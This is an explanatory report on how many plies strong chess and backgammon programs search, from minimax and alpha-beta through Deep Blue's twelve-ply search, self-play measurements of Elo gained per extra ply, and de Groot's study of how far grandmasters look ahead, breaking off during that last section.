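# How many moves ahead strong game programs search: chess, backgammon and TD-Gammon

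## What does it mean to search a number of moves ahead?

Programs that play chess, backgammon and similar board games usually choose a move by looking ahead. They generate the available moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on for as long as time allows. Then they score the positions at the end of these lines and play the move with the best prospects. How far ahead a program must look to play well varies greatly from game to game. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about twelve turns ahead. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, came close to the best human players while looking only one or two turns ahead. These figures are not directly comparable, because chess and backgammon programmers count depth differently and modern chess programs rarely examine every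 line to the depth they report.

### The game tree

The possible continuations from a position form a game tree. The current position is the root, every legal move is a branch to a new position, and the positions where the program stops looking are the leaves. One turn by one player is a ply, which some writers call a "half-move". Chess players use "move" for a turn by each side, so a search of twelve plies covers six moves. The branching factor is the average number of branches from a position, about 35 in chess.

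In a small game, a program can follow every line to the end. Plaat (1996), in *Research & Re-search*, a doctoral thesis on search algorithms, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where the program only has to recognise a win, a loss or a draw at the end of each line. The full tree of chess is far too big for that, so a chess program stops early and applies an evaluation function, a rule or network that scores a position without searching further. Traditional evaluation functions add up features such as material, mobility, king safety and pawn structure. The score is a guess, and searching lets the program make that guess later, when more of the fighting is over. Plaat adds that searching deeper works badly unless a position's score correlates strongly with the scores of the positions that follow it.

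### One ply, then two

Suppose White can play A, B or C, and Black has two replies to each. The numbers are scores from White's side, so Black wants them low.

| White's move | Score right after the move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Value at 2 plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +4 | −5 | −5 |
| B | +1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A program that searches one ply ahead uses only the first column of scores and plays A, which might, for example, capture a defended piece. At two plies, the program assumes that Black will pick whichever reply is worse for White. A then loses five points, so B is the best move, with a value of 0. This method, called minimax, takes the maximum where White chooses and the minimum where Black chooses, and passes the values back up to the root.

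The program does not need every number in the table. Suppose it examines the moves in order and keeps the best result so far. After A and B, it has a guaranteed 0. It turns to C, and Black's first reply scores −1. Black can therefore hold White to −1 or worse after C, whatever the second reply is worth, so the program skips that reply and discards C. This method is called alpha-beta pruning, and it always gives the same value as minimax. The number of positions it skips depends on the order in which it examines them. If the program had started with B, and then examined the −5 reply to A before the +4 reply, it could have skipped the +4 reply too.

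With a branching factor of b and a depth of d plies, plain minimax has to score b^d leaves. Plaat works this out for a chess machine that scores a million positions a second and has to make forty moves in two hours. It can score 180 million positions per move. With a branching factor of 35, that is between 35^5 (about 53 million) and 35^6 (about 1.8 billion), so the machine searches between five and six plies deep.

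Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering scores only b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 leaves, on the order of b^(d/2). The exponent halves because, to prove that a line is good, a player must consider every reply by the opponent but needs only one good answer to each. At six plies, this reduces 1.8 billion leaves to about 86,000. The same budget of 180 million positions is now enough for ten plies but not eleven. No real program orders its moves perfectly, since that would require knowing the best moves before searching. But programs improve the order by searching to one ply, then two, then three, starting each search with the moves that did best in the previous one.

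### Adding dice

Now suppose Black rolls a die before replying, and the reply Black would prefer is legal only after a six. After any other roll, Black has to play the other reply. Move A is then worth +4 on five rolls out of six and −5 on a six, an average of (5 × 4 − 5) / 6 = 2.5. B averages about 1.7 and C about 0.7, so the program returns to A, the move it would have played without considering Black's replies. This choice depends on the odds, though. If Black can also choose after a five, A drops to 1.0 and B, at about 1.3, is best again.

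This is expectimax, which keeps the maximum and minimum of ordinary search and adds a level of probability-weighted averages for each dice roll. Dice also make pruning harder. The −1 that was enough to rule out C in the earlier example now applies to only one roll in six. Hauk (2004), in *Search in Trees with Chance Nodes*, tested a remedy by Bruce Ballard that relies on knowing the highest and lowest possible scores. If scores run from −10 to +10, a program that has seen C's −1 must allow for +10 on each of the other five rolls, which would give C an average of about 8.2, well above A's 2.5. The program has to look at four more rolls before it can rule out C even if the last roll scores +10.

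A roll of two dice in backgammon has 21 distinct outcomes, each with about 20 legal plays, so every ply after the first multiplies the number of positions to evaluate by roughly 420. In *PureTD*, a study of a backgammon program that learned by playing itself, Strehl (2026) measured this factor at 397 over 100,000 games without the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes. Hauk puts a full three-ply search at about 3.5 million positions. At 0.05 milliseconds per evaluation, which is realistic for a neural network in 2004, that search takes about three minutes. A four-ply search takes 21 hours, and a five-ply search takes roughly a year.

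### Two ways of counting in backgammon

A backgammon player rolls the dice before choosing a move. The simplest program lists the legal plays for that roll, uses its network to score the position after each, and picks the best. By the chess count, this is a one-ply search. *The depth to search and plies*, part of the manual for GNU Backgammon, a free program that researchers often use as a benchmark, calls it 0-ply and notes that the commercial program Snowie calls it 1-ply. GNU Backgammon's *What are Plies?* says Snowie may be counting "playing" plies, which start with the player's own move, while GNU Backgammon counts "position evaluation" plies, which start after that move.

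Recent papers, including Strehl's, tend to follow GNU Backgammon's count. Snowie's count matches the *Search Interval* of eXtreme Gammon, a commercial program that is among the strongest available. In both, 1-ply means the network's direct output. Tesauro and Galperin also used the chess count when they referred to TD-Gammon's "1-ply level" in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025), a 1996 paper since put online.

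| What the program examines | Chess count, Snowie, eXtreme Gammon | GNU Backgammon, Strehl |
|---|---|---|
| Its own plays for the roll it has | 1-ply | 0-ply |
| Also the opponent's rolls and replies | 2-ply | 1-ply |
| Also its own next roll and play | 3-ply | 2-ply |

From here on, this report gives every depth in the chess count, so figures from GNU Backgammon and from papers that share its convention are one higher here than in the source. Hauk's algorithms use a third convention, which subtracts one from the remaining depth at each dice level as well as at each turn, so a depth of 5 there is three plies.

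### Why "depth" can mislead

So far depth has meant full-width depth, where the program examines every legal line to that number of plies, except those that alpha-beta can prove irrelevant. Almost all strong chess programs instead search some lines deeper than others. Stopping at a fixed ply is dangerous in the middle of an exchange, when one side has captured and the other is about to recapture, so programs use search extensions, which give extra plies to forcing lines such as checks and captures. To save time, they also drop moves that look hopeless and search moves that come late in the ordering to a smaller depth. Unlike alpha-beta, these shortcuts can miss a move that matters. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* calls the number that such a program reports nominal depth. The program searches some lines deeper than that number and others much less deeply.

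Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, show how far a program's reported depth can exceed the depth to which it has searched every move. They gave Stockfish 14, a leading alpha-beta program, a corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous composed position with a forced checkmate 30 half-moves (plies) deep. A full-width search to 30 plies would have found the checkmate. Stockfish took about 24 minutes to find it and had reported a depth of 37 by then. This is probably because the solution involves sacrificing a knight when White is already behind in material. A program that sorts promising moves first will put such a move near the end of its list and search it less deeply.

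Reported depths are also a poor way to compare programs. In *Is Stockfish secret simply search depth?*, a thread on the chess programmers' forum TalkChess, one contributor pointed out that anybody can reach a huge depth by pruning hard enough, if they don't care whether it hurts the search. Many programs also report selective depth, the length of the longest line they looked at, but in another TalkChess thread, *seldepth*, the programmer Brian Richardson remarked that its meaning is entirely up to each program's author.

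Backgammon programs also take shortcuts. At three plies, eXtreme Gammon typically analyses only about four candidate plays, chosen by first ranking all the plays at one ply. This kind of filter seems to reduce accuracy very little. Strehl's version kept five or six of roughly 20 plays for a two-ply search, and on 10,000 positions it chose the same play as the full-width search more than 99.9% of the time. This is decent evidence that a two-ply figure in backgammon can be taken literally, unlike Stockfish's depth of 37.

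### Policy networks, value networks and Monte Carlo tree search

A value network is a neural network used as an evaluation function. It estimates the expected result from a given position. A policy network gives each move in a position a probability of being the best one. A program can use either network to choose a move without a search tree. It can score the position after each legal move with the value network and play the move with the best score, as in one-ply backgammon, or it can play the move to which the policy network gives the highest probability.

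AlphaZero, the program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself chess, has one network with both outputs and uses them to steer a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The search builds its tree one line at a time. From the root it follows, at each position s, the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + C · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average result of the lines that have gone through that move so far, P is the policy network's probability for the move, N(s) counts the visits to all moves from the position, N(s,a) counts the visits to this move, and C sets how much the program explores. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the average for each move on the line back to the root. P has the most influence on the formula early on, but Q becomes more important as visits accumulate. After thousands or millions of rounds,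 the program plays the move it has visited most.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) deliberately leaves some moves out. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, describes this as a major change for people used to minimax, which tries every move in case a harmless-looking one hides an attack. MCTS therefore has no meaningful full-width depth, and the depth that such programs display is only an estimate. The number of positions or simulations is a better measure of their effort.

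Leela Chess Zero, an open reconstruction of AlphaZero, searched 60 million positions in the chess problem Plaskett's Puzzle without finding the mate. Of those positions, 92.5% followed a single wrong first move. Its policy network had given the correct first move a probability of 7.4%. Once Maharaj and colleagues played that move for it, Leela needed 5.5 million positions to find the rest of the solution, compared with around 500 million for Stockfish.

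### How to say that one player is stronger

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to take about 64% of the available score, and one rated 200 points above about 76%. Ratings can be compared only within one pool of players. freerangestats.info's *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016) illustrates this with FIBS, a backgammon server where newcomers start at 1500 and the best programs stood near 2100. If those programs had a pool of their own under the same rules, their ratings would average about 1500, even though they played just as well. Stockfish's developers consider it almost impossible to rate their program on the human scale, because it is now so much stronger than people that games against them give hardly any information about its rating.

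Backgammon has a more direct measure, equity, which is the number of points a player expects to win from a position on average. An ordinary win counts 1, a gammon (the loser has not taken off any checkers) counts 2 and the rarer backgammon counts 3, all multiplied by the value of the doubling cube. Writers often give small differences in thousandths of a point, or mEq. One way to estimate equity is a rollout, in which a program plays the position to the end many times with random dice and averages the results.

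The performance rating (PR) is 500 times the average equity lost per unforced decision, so lower is better. A PR of 1.0 means losing an average of 0.002 points per decision. According to Strehl, a body that awards titles to human players requires a PR of 4 or less for a grandmaster, and experts generally regard anything below about 2 as superhuman. *Confidence intervals for PR* (Madsen, 2025) points out that the PR from a single match reveals little about a player's strength, because some matches contain harder decisions than others. In Strehl's figures, eXtreme Gammon determines how much equity each play loses, so a player who understood a position better than eXtreme Gammon does would still get a higher PR when it disagreed.

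## How deep did chess programs search when they caught the world champion?

In the 1970s chess programmers disagreed about whether a computer should play the way people do. One camp wanted programs that reasoned explicitly about their moves. The other accepted any method that won games, which in practice meant searching deeper. According to Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, the second camp took over once programmers noticed that a program's rating rose almost linearly with its search depth, by about 200 points for each extra ply.

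David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University wrote the program that did most to settle the argument, Chess 4.0, and its successors. Murray Campbell, who later worked on Deep Blue, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) that Slate and Atkin tried brute force although it seemed impossible, and found that it beat their carefully engineered knowledge-based program. Frey reports in *CHESS 4.5 and CHESS 4.6* that early in 1976 they estimated the brute-force program's rating at about 1800, when the average tournament player was rated around 1500. The program won the Minnesota Open in February 1977.

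Chess 4.7 then played David Levy, an International Master. In 1968 Levy had bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the 1978 match 4.5 to 1.5 and collected the money. But Ken Regan points out in *Chess and Informatics* that the game Levy lost was the first a computer had ever won against a master. A year later the Northwestern program passed a rating of 2000.

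### Belle plays itself

Belle was a dedicated chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories. At the 1980 world computer championship, it tied with Chaos, one of the last strong programs that searched only selected moves, and then won the playoff easily. In *Computer Chess and Search* (1991), Tony Marsland considered this perhaps the best evidence so far that a deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. Belle's rating passed 2200, the American master level, in 1983. Thompson later remembered it searching eight full plies "easily" and guessed its strength at about 2300.

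Thompson tested the effect of depth by having Belle play a copy of itself set to a different depth. One playoff between two quite different programs can't isolate that effect. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes the design of the two Belle experiments. In the first, which Thompson published in 1982, each version from three to seven plies played 20 games against the version one ply deeper, for 100 games in all. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply version. Those results correspond to gaps of about 240 and 170 Elo points. Over the whole experiment, the average gain was 246 points per ply.

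In the second experiment, Condon and Thompson had six versions, searching from four to nine plies, play 20 games against each of the others, for a total of 300 games. Each extra ply added an average of 217 rating points. This time the gains shrank somewhat once the ratings passed about 2000, at around six plies.

A gain of this size fits a rule of thumb from the same period that doubling a program's speed adds about 100 points. With alpha-beta, each extra ply multiplied the number of positions searched by roughly 5.5, close to the 5.9 (√35) that perfect move ordering would give in a typical position. A factor of 5.5 is about two and a half doublings, so one ply should add about 250 points.

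Thompson also used his results to guess how deep a machine would have to search to challenge the best humans. In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), he says that some "really fake-y back of the envelope calculations" from the early 1980s had put the answer at around 12 or 13 plies. He thought a machine searching that deep might not win the world title but would be a comparable player. His forecast allows for sharply diminishing returns from deeper search. Belle's rating of 2300 was about 500 points below the 2815 or so that Kasparov later held. Closing that gap in four or five plies would take 100 to 130 points per ply, around half of what Belle had gained per ply in self-play.

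Matches of 20 games were enough to show that Belle played better when it searched deeper, but not whether the gains flattened, with the seventh ply worth less than the fifth. For example, the five-ply version scored 14.5 points out of 20 against the four-ply version. By Heinz's formula for the margin of error, its true expected score lies between 53% and 92%, which corresponds to a rating gap of 20 to 425 points. Heinz estimates that an experiment needs at least 1,000 games per match to detect diminishing returns, and found them with that many games when a later program, Fritz 6, played itself.

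### Deep Thought and the 3400 forecast

By the mid-1980s the strongest machines were Cray Blitz and Hitech. Cray Blitz ran on a Cray supercomputer and searched about 100,000 positions a second. Hitech, built at Carnegie Mellon University with one chip for each of the board's 64 squares, searched about 120,000. Feng-hsiung Hsu, then a graduate student there, worked out how to fit a move generator based on Belle's onto a single chip. He and a few fellow students used the chip and borrowed parts to build ChipTest, which reached 400,000 to 500,000 positions a second and won every game at the 1987 North American computer championship.

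ChipTest also departed from brute force by using singular extensions, which search further wherever the program has found only one good reply. Hsu devised them after noticing games in which two programs entered a line of forced moves too long for either to search to the end, and one turned out to be winning by luck. In one game, singular extensions let the machine announce a checkmate within 19 moves, or up to 37 plies.

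Its successor, Deep Thought, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament when it defeated Bent Larsen in 1988. By the summer of 1990, it was searching 750,000 positions a second, had scored 50% in ten games against grandmasters and held an American rating of 2552. Hsu and his colleagues expected their next machine, more than 1,000 times as fast, to search 14 or 15 plies in most positions. By their figure, each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by six, so a thousandfold speedup adds just under four plies. Deep Thought must therefore have been searching ten or eleven plies in most positions.

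The same four plies, at 200 points each, produced a startling prediction. The new machine would play at a level of 3400, about 500 points above the highest rating Kasparov had reached, and might beat Kasparov as early as 1992. Kasparov told the team that such a machine might defeat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" (Anatoly Karpov was the previous champion.)

Alliot (1990), in a chess newsgroup post titled *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, passed on an objection from a French commentator, Pierre Nolot. Nolot asked why the Deep Thought team wrote only of a serious challenge when a player rated 3400 should score about 24 points out of 25 against one rated 2800. Hsu replied in the same thread that the 3400 figure was "simple minded extrapolation" and that the English version made the team's reservations clear.

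A chart in Hsu's slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, plots rating on the international scale against "normalized" search depth from 4 to 13 plies. Belle appears at each depth from four to eight plies. The chart also shows Hitech, Deep Thought, a prototype of Deep Blue, Kasparov and a "target zone" for Deep Blue.

The five Belles in this chart differ only in depth, so the slope between them fairly shows how much searching deeper helped one program. The later points are for different machines, with better evaluation functions and, from ChipTest onwards, singular extensions, so a line through all the points would attribute to depth the gains from a decade of other improvements in chess programming.

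Hsu was also wary of it. In the next slides he called speed apparently necessary but doubted that it was enough. He described Deep Thought as a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches, because a strong human who plays a machine repeatedly discovers the gaps in its chess knowledge. Levy beat Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984, although the two were of similar strength on paper. In October 1989 Kasparov easily beat a six-processor version of Deep Thought that searched more than two million positions a second.

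### Deep Blue's twelve plies

The working chips for the machine that played Kasparov in a full match in February 1996 arrived only three weeks before it was ready. It had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. The score was 2–2 after four games, and Kasparov won the last two. The version that played him again in May 1997 had 480 redesigned chips in a 30-processor IBM supercomputer, and it won 3.5–2.5.

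*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) estimates that the machine reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies in a three-minute search, based on a fit to the times at which it completed each depth during the 1997 match. In searches longer than a minute, it searched an average of 126 million positions a second, with about 100 million in tactical positions and close to 200 million in quiet ones.

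*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) explains how Deep Blue divided a 12-ply search. One processor searched the first four plies, which multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand. All 30 processors then searched these positions four plies deeper, which multiplied the number by another thousand. The chess chips did the last four plies and the quiescence search, which follows captures, and in Deep Blue some checks, until the position is calm enough to score. The ordinary processors searched the first eight plies but handled fewer than 1% of the positions, so the team could make this part of the search as selective as it liked without slowing the machine down.

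According to Campbell and his co-authors, Deep Blue's selective search typically reduced its full-width depth by two plies, so a plain search on the same hardware would have reached about 14. They accepted this because Deep Thought had lost a correspondence match to the American master Mike Valvo, who had clearly calculated much further ahead than the machine. No uniform search would ever be fast enough to follow a strong human down a long forcing line. The full-width search was there as "insurance" against simple errors, and the team felt that 12 plies was enough.

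The program kept a credit total for each side to decide when to search a line more deeply. When one side made a forcing move and the other had only one good reply, or very few, the pair of moves earned credit, say 1.75 plies. A single pair didn't trigger an extension, because the normal search usually reached past it anyway. A second pair brought the total to 3.5, above the threshold of 2, so the program searched two plies deeper along that line and reduced the total to 1.5. When one side used credit, the other lost the same amount. Otherwise, the program could have kept extending a line almost indefinitely while both sides made forced moves.

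To show the effect, the team ran two positions from the 1997 match, one of which had looked quiet, on Deep Blue Jr., a version with a single processor node. At a nominal depth of 12 plies, the software part of the search ranged from 8 to 23 plies deep in one position and from 8 to 24 in the other. With the chips' own extensions, which the team could only estimate by simulation, the longest lines came to between 29 and 40 plies.

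| Machine or forecast | Full-width depth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Belle, early 1980s | about 8 plies | about 2300 |
| Thompson's forecast, early 1980s | 12–13 plies | comparable to the world champion |
| Deep Thought, 1990 | 10–11 plies, from the team's figures | 2552 |
| Deep Thought team's forecast, 1990 | 14–15 plies | 3400 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 12.2 plies | about 2875, over six games |

Deep Blue's rating in the table is based on Kasparov's international rating, while the others are on or near the American scale, so only large differences are meaningful. Even so, Thompson's rough estimate was remarkably accurate, and more accurate than the 1990 extrapolation. This was partly luck, because Thompson was imagining a faster Belle. With Deep Blue's hardware, Belle would have searched 14 plies, but without the long extensions and with much less knowledge of chess.

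### Where the positions went

At 126 million positions a second, Deep Blue searched about 22.7 billion positions in three minutes. By the 35^(d/2) estimate for alpha-beta with perfect move ordering, a depth of 12.2 takes 35^6.1 positions, or about 2.6 billion. The machine therefore searched nearly nine times as many positions as the simplest estimate requires. The second term of the exact formula roughly doubles the estimate at an even depth such as 12, so a surplus of four to nine times is a fairer statement. (Hsu speaks of close to 40 billion positions per move, but that assumes a sustained speed of 200 million a second.)

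Quiescence search alone could account for a large part of this. Hsu estimates that it usually multiplies the number of positions by two to four. The extra positions were well worth searching. In an early test, a program with quiescence search could match one without it that looked four plies deeper, and four more plies can multiply the number of positions by a thousand. The rest of the surplus came from the extensions, moves examined in the wrong order, and repeated searches. The chips could only test whether a position was better or worse than a given score, so finding an exact score took several searches.

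For a perfect full-width search of all 22.7 billion positions, the same formula gives a depth of 13.4 plies, while the team's estimate of a two-ply sacrifice implies about 14. Both can be true because 35 is only an average, and the number of legal moves falls as pieces come off the board. The formula also counts a position again each time a different order of moves leads to it, but Deep Blue's software kept a table of positions it had already searched, so it didn't have to search them twice.

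Idle chips, however, do not explain the surplus, because the average of 126 million positions a second counts only positions the machine actually searched. The 480 chips together could have searched about a billion a second, roughly eight times as many. The team estimated that the parallel search was about 8% efficient in tactical positions and 12% in quiet ones, so the 480 chips did the useful work of about 40 to 60. Much of the lost capacity was time when chips had nothing to search.

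### Was it the depth that won?

One argument for depth is that no machine that searched eight plies came near the world champion, while the one that beat him searched twelve and far beyond. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that sceptics kept predicting that the programs' ratings would level off, first around 2200, then at 2400, then at 2500, and redrew the graph each time the programs went past. Thompson (1990), introducing a book on computer chess, wrote that the strongest programs had no real secrets and were "intensive applications of technology and known techniques".

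Deep Blue's speed roughly doubled between the match it lost and the match it won. Each extra ply requires searching about six times as many positions, so doubling the speed adds about 0.4 of a ply, or about 100 rating points by the old rule of thumb. After the 1996 match, the team decided that the search was acceptable and left the code that divided it among the processors largely alone. Campbell and his co-authors write that they spent the "vast majority" of their time before the rematch designing, testing and tuning a new evaluation function. Hsu says that more software work could have made the machine two to four times faster, but that the team chose to work on its chess knowledge instead.

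The evaluation function grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Many of the new ones addressed specific mistakes from the 1996 match or from practice games against Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who came in almost daily to play the machine and report suspicious moves. One new feature concerned rooks, which are more valuable on a file with no pawns in their way. The new chip could detect when a pawn blocking a rook might soon leave the file by capturing, and it gave the rook about half the value of an open file. According to the team, this was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won.

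In an ordinary program, adding this kind of knowledge leaves less time for searching, because every new feature takes time to compute. Deep Blue's chips checked for all their features in parallel, so the features added between the two versions took no extra time. Scoring one position the way the chip did would have taken up to 40,000 instructions on a general-purpose computer. A good part of the hardware's speed therefore went into evaluating positions, not just searching deeper.

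The best test of how much the chess knowledge helped was an accident. Early in 1997 a hardware bug left the team with a single chip running at 7% to 14% of its proper speed, about as fast as the fastest commercial chess program on a PC at the time. The chip played ten games against two of the leading commercial programs and won them all. Hsu calculates with about 95% confidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger at roughly equal speed. Equal speed doesn't mean exactly the same depth, because the chip had its own search extensions. Hsu also warns that the commercial programs had serious positional weaknesses that the chip repeatedly exploited, so the margin is weak evidence of its strength against humans. Still, if depth were all that mattered, a machine without a clear speed advantage would be unlikely to win 10–0.

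Deep Blue Jr. shows roughly how well the program played with the same knowledge but less speed. With 24 chips it searched 20 to 30 million positions a second, perhaps a fifth as many as the full machine, which should make its search about one ply shallower. It scored better than three to one against the project's grandmasters, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s. Hsu estimates that this put it at over 2700, among the ten best players in the world. The team considered having the full machine answer Kasparov within five or ten seconds on every move, but they were too scared to try it. Campbell explained that the last two minutes of a search might add only one ply, and they guessed that constant pressure on Kasparov would be worth more.

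The Deep Blue team concluded that the victory was "not the result of any one factor", and that the large search, the selective extensions and the complex evaluation function were all critical. This seems right, but nobody played the matches that would show how much each contributed, such as Kasparov against a Deep Blue that searched 14 plies uniformly with no extensions, or against one with the 1996 evaluation function and the speed of the 1997 chips.

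The match result is weak evidence of Deep Blue's strength. Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6 against a player rated 2815, which gives a performance rating of about 2875, but Hsu says nobody should take that figure too seriously with so few games. Heinz's margin of error isn't reliable unless each side has scored more than four points, which is impossible in a six-game match. The score was 2.5 each before the last game, so a draw would have tied the match. That game lasted only 19 moves. Kasparov chose an opening that let Deep Blue sacrifice a knight for a huge attack, and Campbell considers that choice a particularly poor one against a computer.

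## How much is an extra ply worth, and how far ahead do strong players look?

Belle gained more than 200 rating points per ply when it played copies of itself in the early 1980s, and the forecast of 3400 for Deep Thought's successor relied on later plies adding as much. Most programmers suspected that the gain had to shrink eventually, but it took nearly twenty years to show it. Heinz lists several attempts from the 1990s. Hitech, Phoenix and The Turk played copies of themselves at depths of up to nine plies, and all gained roughly 200 points per ply with no clear decline. The matches lasted between 16 and 80 games, too few to distinguish a gain of 200 points from one of 150.

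The Hitech team also tested Lotech, a version of their program with less chess knowledge. Lotech gained 232 points per ply and Hitech 195. Lotech's larger gain is what one would expect if searching deeper makes up for missing knowledge, although with 16 games per match the difference could easily be chance.

Other researchers had a program search the same position to increasing depths and counted how often its chosen move changed. Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn did this with 347 positions and Hyatt's program Crafty. Between 9 and 14 plies, Crafty switched to a new best move about 15% to 17% of the time at each step, with hardly any decline. Heinz's program, DarkThought, still switched about 15% of the time at 16 plies. These steady rates don't establish that deeper search keeps improving play, because the new move may be only slightly better than the old one, or even worse. To measure the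 improvement, researchers have to make the programs play games.

### Fritz 6 against itself

Heinz used Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time, and had each version from 6 to 12 plies play the version one ply shallower. He limited Fritz's nominal depth, so its pruning and search extensions worked as usual, and the deeper version could take as long as it needed. His first report covered 17,150 games. In 2,500 of these, two identical eight-ply versions played each other as a check, and White scored 51.4%.

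Heinz later extended every match to 3,000 games. *Self-Play*, Haworth's 2003 note on the experiment's statistics, gives the final results.

| Match (plies) | Deeper version won | Drawn | Deeper version lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 v 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 134 |
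| 10 v 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 115 |
| 11 v 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 92 |
| 12 v 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 84 |

The twelfth ply was worth half as much as the seventh. Heinz had already shown with 95% confidence that the gains at 9 to 12 plies were smaller than those at 6 to 8. Haworth found this confidence level too cautious, partly because Heinz had treated each draw as half a win and half a loss, which makes the results look noisier than they are. Haworth calculated with more than 99.9% confidence that the gain falls from the sixth ply to the eighth, tenth and twelfth, and from the seventh to the ninth and eleventh. The gains from neighbouring plies are harder to tell apart, and the seventh ply even did slightly better than the sixth. Haworth wondered whether the value of an extra ply might rise at very shallow depths before it starts to fall.

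The table's figure for the nine-ply version is odd. In Heinz's first report, that version scored 66% over 2,500 games, a gain of 118 points. If Heinz simply added 500 games to reach 3,000, it must have scored 78% in the new ones, which is far too big a jump to be luck. The earlier figure also fits the trend better, though the overall decline appears with either one.

The deeper version lost about 11% of its games at almost every depth, but it won fewer and drew more as depth increased. The shrinking benefit of an extra ply may therefore reflect the tendency of good chess to end in draws. As a rough check, if draws are left out, the seven-ply version won 85% of its games against the six-ply version, and the twelve-ply version won 75% against the eleven-ply version. The advantage of an extra ply then falls from about 300 Elo points to about 190, a drop of a bit over a third, compared with a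 half when draws count. Draws explain some of the diminishing returns but probably not all.

### Putting depths on the human scale

In 2013, Diogo Ferreira extended the measurements to Houdini 1.5a, a much stronger program, using 24,000 games at depths from 6 to 20 plies. Ferreira's fit puts the gain at about 142 rating points per ply at depth 6 and about 66 at depth 20. A 66-point advantage means scoring just over 59%, so even the twentieth ply helped considerably.

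Self-play gives only the rating differences between versions. To turn these into ratings comparable with people's, Ferreira analysed the quality of play in the 2013 Candidates Tournament, which decided who would challenge the world champion, and used the results to estimate the human rating that corresponds to Houdini at 20 plies. Subtracting the differences from this estimate gives the ratings at other depths. The table shows how far each version falls below the 20-ply one if the gain per ply declines in a straight line between the two fitted values.

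| Houdini 1.5a depth | Gain per ply at this depth | Elo below the 20-ply version |
|---|---|---|
| 20 plies | 66 | 0 |
| 18 plies | 77 | 140 |
| 16 plies | 88 | 310 |
| 14 plies | 99 | 490 |
| 12 plies | 109 | 700 |
| 10 plies | 120 | 930 |
| 8 plies | 131 | 1,180 |
| 6 plies | 142 | 1,460 |

These figures apply only to Houdini 1.5a, because they depend on its pruning, extensions and evaluation function. At 12 plies, Houdini gained about 109 points per ply, while Fritz 6 gained 84. The human ratings are less certain than the differences, because they all depend on a single tournament. They are probably least certain at the bottom of the table. Two copies of a program have the same weaknesses, so the deeper one may beat the shallower one more reliably than it would beat a person as strong as the shallower one, and any such error adds up over 14 plies.

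Such a table measures only how good the moves are, so a grandmaster whose moves are as good as Houdini's at 16 plies isn't necessarily looking 16 plies ahead. A player can find equally good moves with a much shallower search and better judgement, and newer chess programs have done something similar.

### Newer programs on old computers

On a home computer from 1999, Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, searches about 127,000 positions a second, a thousandth of Deep Blue's average speed. Slowed further to the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II from 1997, it still has an estimated rating of about 3,000. It should fall to roughly Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486, a processor people could already buy in 1994. Desktop computers were therefore fast enough to run a world-class chess program before Deep Blue first played Kasparov, but nobody knew how to write one.

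Some of the improvement comes from sharper pruning. At 127,000 positions a second, a program searches about 23 million positions in three minutes. That is enough for nine plies if each ply multiplies the number of positions by six, as it did for the Deep Thought team, or 24 plies if the program discards so many moves that each ply only doubles the number. The deeper search is better only if the discarded moves were bad.

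A better evaluation function can detect some problems without a deeper search. If a program has no term for a trapped bishop, its score won't change until it searches far enough to reach the bishop's loss, which may take eight plies. A program with that term can lower the score immediately. The term saves those eight plies in this position but none in most others, which is one reason an improvement in evaluation can't be equated with a fixed number of extra plies.

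Since a ply means something different in each program, it is often better to measure the gain from doubling the number of positions searched. Houdini 3, a later version of Ferreira's program, gained 303 points when it went from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move, 156 points from 64,000 to 128,000, and only 79 from two million to four million. Stockfish 8 gained just 14 points when its time was doubled from 45 to 90 seconds on a modern computer, but the match was only 100 games, so the true gain could be several times as large or even zero. The estimates for old hardware come from chaining many such matches together, and the errors add up. They are good enough to show that the software improved enormously, but I wouldn't trust them to the nearest 100 points.

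### What de Groot found

Psychologists can't set a person's search depth as they can a program's, so they have mostly asked chess players to think aloud. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and strong player, published the classic study in 1946. He showed players an unfamiliar position, asked them to choose a move as they would in a game, and wrote down what they said. The records show how many positions a player mentioned, how many different first moves they considered and how long each line was.

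Five of the players were world-class grandmasters, whose ratings in their best years would have been around 2560 to 2690. Five were experts, a level of about 2000 to 2200. The grandmasters chose much better moves, but they hardly looked any further ahead.

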